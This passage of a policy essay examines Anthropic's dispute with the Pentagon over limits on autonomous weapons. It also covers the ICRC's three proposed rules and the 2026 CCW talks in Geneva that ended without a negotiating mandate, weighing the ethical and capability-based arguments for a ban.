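On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

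Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain its military business. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was rapidly switching to other suppliers.

### Whether a supplier may limit an elected government

Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the case more moderately. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. The argument runs roughly like this:

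1. Decisions about how a country fights belong to officials who answer to its citizens.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use makes one of those decisions itself.
3. So a supplier must not forbid lawful military uses.

This argument rests on rightful authority, as do some arguments for keeping humans in lethal decisions, but it supports the side that wants fewer limits on the weapons. It does not depend on how reliable Claude is, because an elected government could claim the right to judge the risk for itself even if Amodei were right about the model's faults.

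Amodei accepts the first premise, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it may choose whichever contractors suit it. The second premise is more doubtful, because a company that declines to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy from someone else, and the government did so within hours. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military contracts with Google and xAI as well.

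The premise would be stronger if only one company could do the work, or if the company had a say during operations. Michael claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If a commander had to phone a company during a battle, it would be fair to call that a veto. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its terms of use.

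Elected government also includes Congress, which had not settled the question by law. Rutter complains that the rules for AI in war now come from private bargaining between companies and procurement officials, and he wants binding standards in statutes and treaties. His complaint applies to both sides, because where there is little law, a few Pentagon officials make the choice under a contract for "any lawful use" and share it with a few executives under a contract with exceptions.

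### If a later model passed an agreed test

Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic and the Pentagon agree on a standard for a drone that attacks vehicles on country roads. It must choose the wrong vehicle in fewer than one attack in 1,000, even when an enemy tries to fool it. A new version of Claude passes, with no errors in about 3,000 independent trials. The February statement would then commit the company to something like this:

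1. Anthropic refuses to supply models for fully autonomous weapons because they are not reliable enough and proper guardrails do not exist.
2. This model is reliable enough for this use, and proper guardrails now exist.
3. So the reasons Anthropic gave for refusing do not apply to this model and this use.

This does not mean Anthropic must sell the model, since a company can decline business for other reasons. But Amodei also writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. If the weapon worked and could protect American troops, he would have a reason to supply it and would need new grounds for refusing.

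Passing the test would not settle the matter for every weapon. It would provide little evidence about use in towns and no certainty about the next version of Claude, since each version is a newly trained model that would have to be tested from the start. According to Transformer, general-purpose models would first need new safety benchmarks and extensive training on battlefield data. It compares this training with the millions of miles of driving data behind Waymo's driverless cars, which still work only in limited, carefully mapped places.

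Amodei's three reasons would also fare differently:

| Reason Amodei has given | Would passing the test remove it? |
|---|---|
| The models are not reliable enough | Yes, for the tested model and conditions |
| Proper oversight and guardrails do not exist | Only if someone also creates them |
| Too few people would have their "fingers on the button" | No, and a reliable weapon could increase the danger |

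If Amodei still holds the third reason, Anthropic should add it to the limit before a model passes. For example, it could require that no single person be able to direct a large number of the weapons. If Anthropic waited, it would resemble the member of parliament who gave speeches about civilians while opposing all killing by machine, and the Pentagon could cite the February statement against it.

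The example also depends on a standard that both sides accept, and the February statement does not provide one. Without such a standard, Anthropic decides alone when its models are ready. It might decide too early, because military contracts are valuable and its rivals are willing to take them. Or it might raise the standard whenever a model came close, and a limit it described as temporary would become permanent.

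### The case for a conditional limit

If Anthropic's main worry is that Claude would kill the wrong people, it is honest to set a limit that ends when Claude becomes reliable. Calling the limit a permanent principle might have pleased more of the company's supporters but would have misled them about what the company would do later.

A conditional limit is also easier for an army to accept. An officer who sees nothing wrong with autonomous weapons can still agree not to use one that might attack his own troops. Amodei presented the limit as a manufacturer's warning about its product and said he was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. The offer of joint research gave the Pentagon a way to get the weapons it might want.

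Hegseth called the concerns understandable but was not persuaded. The Pentagon has its own procedures for testing weapons and wanted to judge the risk itself. Anthropic might have had a better chance if it had proposed a specific test and an independent body to run it, because Hegseth would have found it harder to call that a company's veto. But he also wanted Anthropic to drop its limit on surveillance, and a reliability test could not have resolved that disagreement.

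## The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks of 2026

Anthropic put every fully autonomous weapon under a single limit, which it might later lift. The ICRC (2021) instead proposed three rules for different kinds of autonomous weapon, each with its own reasons. It wanted the 128 states in a United Nations weapons convention to start turning such rules into a treaty when they met in Geneva in November 2026, but they could not agree to.

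### Three rules and their reasons

The ICRC had asked governments to limit autonomous weapons since 2015. In May 2021 it said for the first time that the limits should be binding law, and it recommended three:

- **Unpredictable weapons:** states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- **Weapons that target people:** states should ban the design and use of autonomous weapons to attack human beings.
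- **Other autonomous weapons:** states should restrict what these weapons attack, where, and for how long. For example, armies might use them only against objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians. People should supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

The case for banning unpredictable weapons rests mainly on capability. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, and a commander who cannot tell what will make a drone fire can neither aim it nor limit its effects. Machine learning makes this worse, because even experts may struggle to explain how the software works. The ICRC also cites accountability, since it is hard to hold anyone responsible if nobody can explain why a weapon struck someone.

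The ICRC put ethics first in its case for banning the targeting of people. It objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes", which is close to the argument from dignity. It also wanted to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, which is a capability-based reason.

The restrictions on other weapons rest on both kinds of argument. A weapon that attacks only tanks is less likely to hit a civilian object, because a tank is a military target whatever it is doing. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning, by contrast, may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Limits on time and area also reduce mistakes, but the ICRC wants them partly so that a person can judge each attack.

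The drone over the road would not break the ban on targeting people, because its target profile is a rocket launcher. It would still kill three soldiers whom nobody had looked at, so anyone who thinks a person must choose each victim will find the ban too narrow. A defender of the ban could answer that soldiers can walk away from a rocket launcher but have no way to avoid matching a target profile of a person. The ICRC's restrictions might rule out the drone anyway, because farmers use the same road.

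The drones that reportedly attacked everything they detected near Bakhmut would break the ban on targeting people. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia would break the rule limiting targets to military objects, if investigators are right that its software was searching for propane tanks.

### What more reliable machines would change

| Rule | Reasons that more reliable machines would weaken | Reasons that would remain |
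|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Nobody can limit what they hit | Nobody can explain a wrongful death afterwards |
| Ban on targeting people | They may attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Software should not replace human decisions about life and death |
| Restrictions on the rest | They may hit civilians nearby, or an object that is no longer military | A person should judge each attack and be able to stop it |

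The ban on unpredictable weapons prohibits only weapons with that fault, so it would cover fewer of them as engineers corrected it. It would not suddenly lose its justification, as the invented country's ban on all autonomous weapons did.

Accuracy alone might not exempt a weapon from the ban, though. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 attacks, but nobody understands its software. Its commander can predict roughly how many mistakes it will make, but not when or why they will happen. Whether the ban covers this drone depends on what "sufficiently" means. Finding a way to explain the drone's choices might do more to make it lawful than halving its error rate.

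The ICRC rejects the claim that autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war better than people do. It says the right comparison is between people who use ordinary weapons against targets they choose and people who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. This is fair because a person launches the attack in both cases. But the ICRC then concludes that autonomous weapons always make it harder to obey the law, because the user knows less about the target. That factual claim could be false for some weapons. An officer with a blurred picture and a few seconds to decide may choose targets less well than a drone with good sensors, and the ICRC's comparison would show this.

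### The ban on targeting people disappears from the draft

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 included a version of the ICRC's first rule. It prohibited using the weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also prohibited using them to attack civilians, which is illegal with any weapon. It did not ban weapons that target people.

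The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but mainly to ensure that attacks comply with the law. By that reasoning, a weapon that complied more reliably would need less control. Another passage, based on accountability, said that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, however accurate the machines are.

An earlier draft had protected people indirectly by limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. Article 36 interpreted this as a response to the problems of weapons that target people, in its *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*. The December version referred more loosely to "military objects". By July 2026 the restriction to objects that are military by nature was gone, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

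In January, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the group had dropped a requirement for the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The July draft again required all four qualities, which better engineering could provide. Some participants in the January consultation had also asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records. Such a ban would apply however good the engineering was, but the July draft did not include one.

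In August the ICRC proposed adding a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. It gave three specific reasons:

- **Violations in combat:** it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- **Use by police:** governments might also use the weapons outside war, where human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary.
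- **Misuse:** armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire or modify them.

The danger in combat is a capability-based reason and would no longer apply if machines recognised surrender better than soldiers do. The worry about misuse concerns the spread of the weapons, which greater reliability could make worse. The ICRC mentioned ethical concerns in general terms, but did not list the claim that software should never decide whether a person dies. That omission may have suited a forum that deals mainly with the laws of war, but it made the case for the ban depend more on machines' failings than in 2021.

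The ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations, even without the ban. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that states had not addressed the ethical and legal problem of weapons that target people, and urged governments that value international law to make rules without the others if necessary.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. The convention's Review Conference opened on 16 November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding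 instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

That is more than three-quarters of the 128 members, but the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on reports by Politico and NPR to describe what other governments wanted. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

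*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
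| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The deleted words nearly matched those of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

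These changes threatened some of the ICRC's rules more than others. Negotiators can present a ban on unpredictable weapons as a restatement of the existing law against indiscriminate attacks. They cannot do the same with a ban on targeting people, because existing law allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers and does not require a person to choose each target. An agreement that only codified existing law would therefore probably leave out the ban on targeting people, which is the rule that depends most on ethics.

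The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty, such as Ireland, Brazil and Austria, had softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

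Supporters of a treaty disagreed about the value of the agreement to extend the talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might focus on its shortcomings, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

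### The case against a treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty mostly argue that existing law is enough. The United States largely prefers to let each state control its own weapons in line with the laws of war, and Britain has made a similar argument. Even the experts' draft of December 2025 states that those laws govern every weapon, including "those of the future". Opponents can therefore argue, as Michael Schmitt did in 2013, that a ban is unnecessary for weapons that cannot be used lawfully and harmful for weapons that can.

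This is a good argument against a treaty that only repeats current law, though a specific rule can still help engineers and officers know in advance what the law requires. The ICRC points out that states have often added specific bans to general rules, as they did with anti-personnel mines. In 1868 they banned certain exploding bullets before armies had used them widely.

The argument is weaker against the ban on targeting people, because the ban's supporters want to change the law. They can accept that an accurate weapon would be lawful today and still argue that it should not be. But they then need a reason that does not depend on errors, and most of the specific reasons the ICRC gave in August do.

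Opponents also argue that accurate weapons could spare civilians. The United States made this case in a 2018 paper for the expert group. The ICRC replies, much as Amanda Sharkey does, that armies could still use better technology to help people choose targets. However, this does not help when jamming has cut the radio link.

Another objection is that a ban would bind only the countries that obey it. If Ukraine gave up autonomous drones and Russia did not, Ukrainian pilots would lose drones to jamming while Russian drones got through. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the treaty against anti-personnel mines since 2025 for a similar reason, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. The objection grows stronger as autonomous weapons improve, because a country loses more by giving them up.

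The main public accounts of the November talks don't mention any government making this last argument, although much of the bargaining was private. The Associated Press reported that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want fewer limits on building the weapons, which would give them a reason to resist a treaty whatever they thought of its effects on civilians.

Supporters of a ban can answer that an army may not shoot prisoners just because its enemy does. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose a human target, the enemy's conduct does not make it right. The ICRC's proposal would also let armies keep most of the autonomous weapons they already use, such as guns that shoot down missiles. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people apart from landmines, so armies would have had to give up little under a ban then, but would have to give up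 more once they relied on drones that hunt infantry.

Supporters must also decide where to negotiate. Russia and the United States can each veto any text negotiated inside the convention, so the result may be weak. Around 100 states could adopt a strict ban outside it, but the ban would not bind the countries that stayed away. Løvold thinks serious supporters now have to negotiate outside the convention, as the campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s.

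### A renewed call in December

On 3 December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for a return to a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its title gives the ethical reason that was missing from the specific reasons the ICRC gave in August.

The reason given for a ban could matter before the experts report in 2028. If an army's drones recognised surrender more reliably than its soldiers do, the army could fairly ask for an exemption from a ban based on the danger that drones will miss a surrender, but not from one based on the belief that a person must make the decision to kill. But governments have not yet agreed to negotiate a ban, and Russia has shown that one delegation can keep the word "prohibitions" out of the text.
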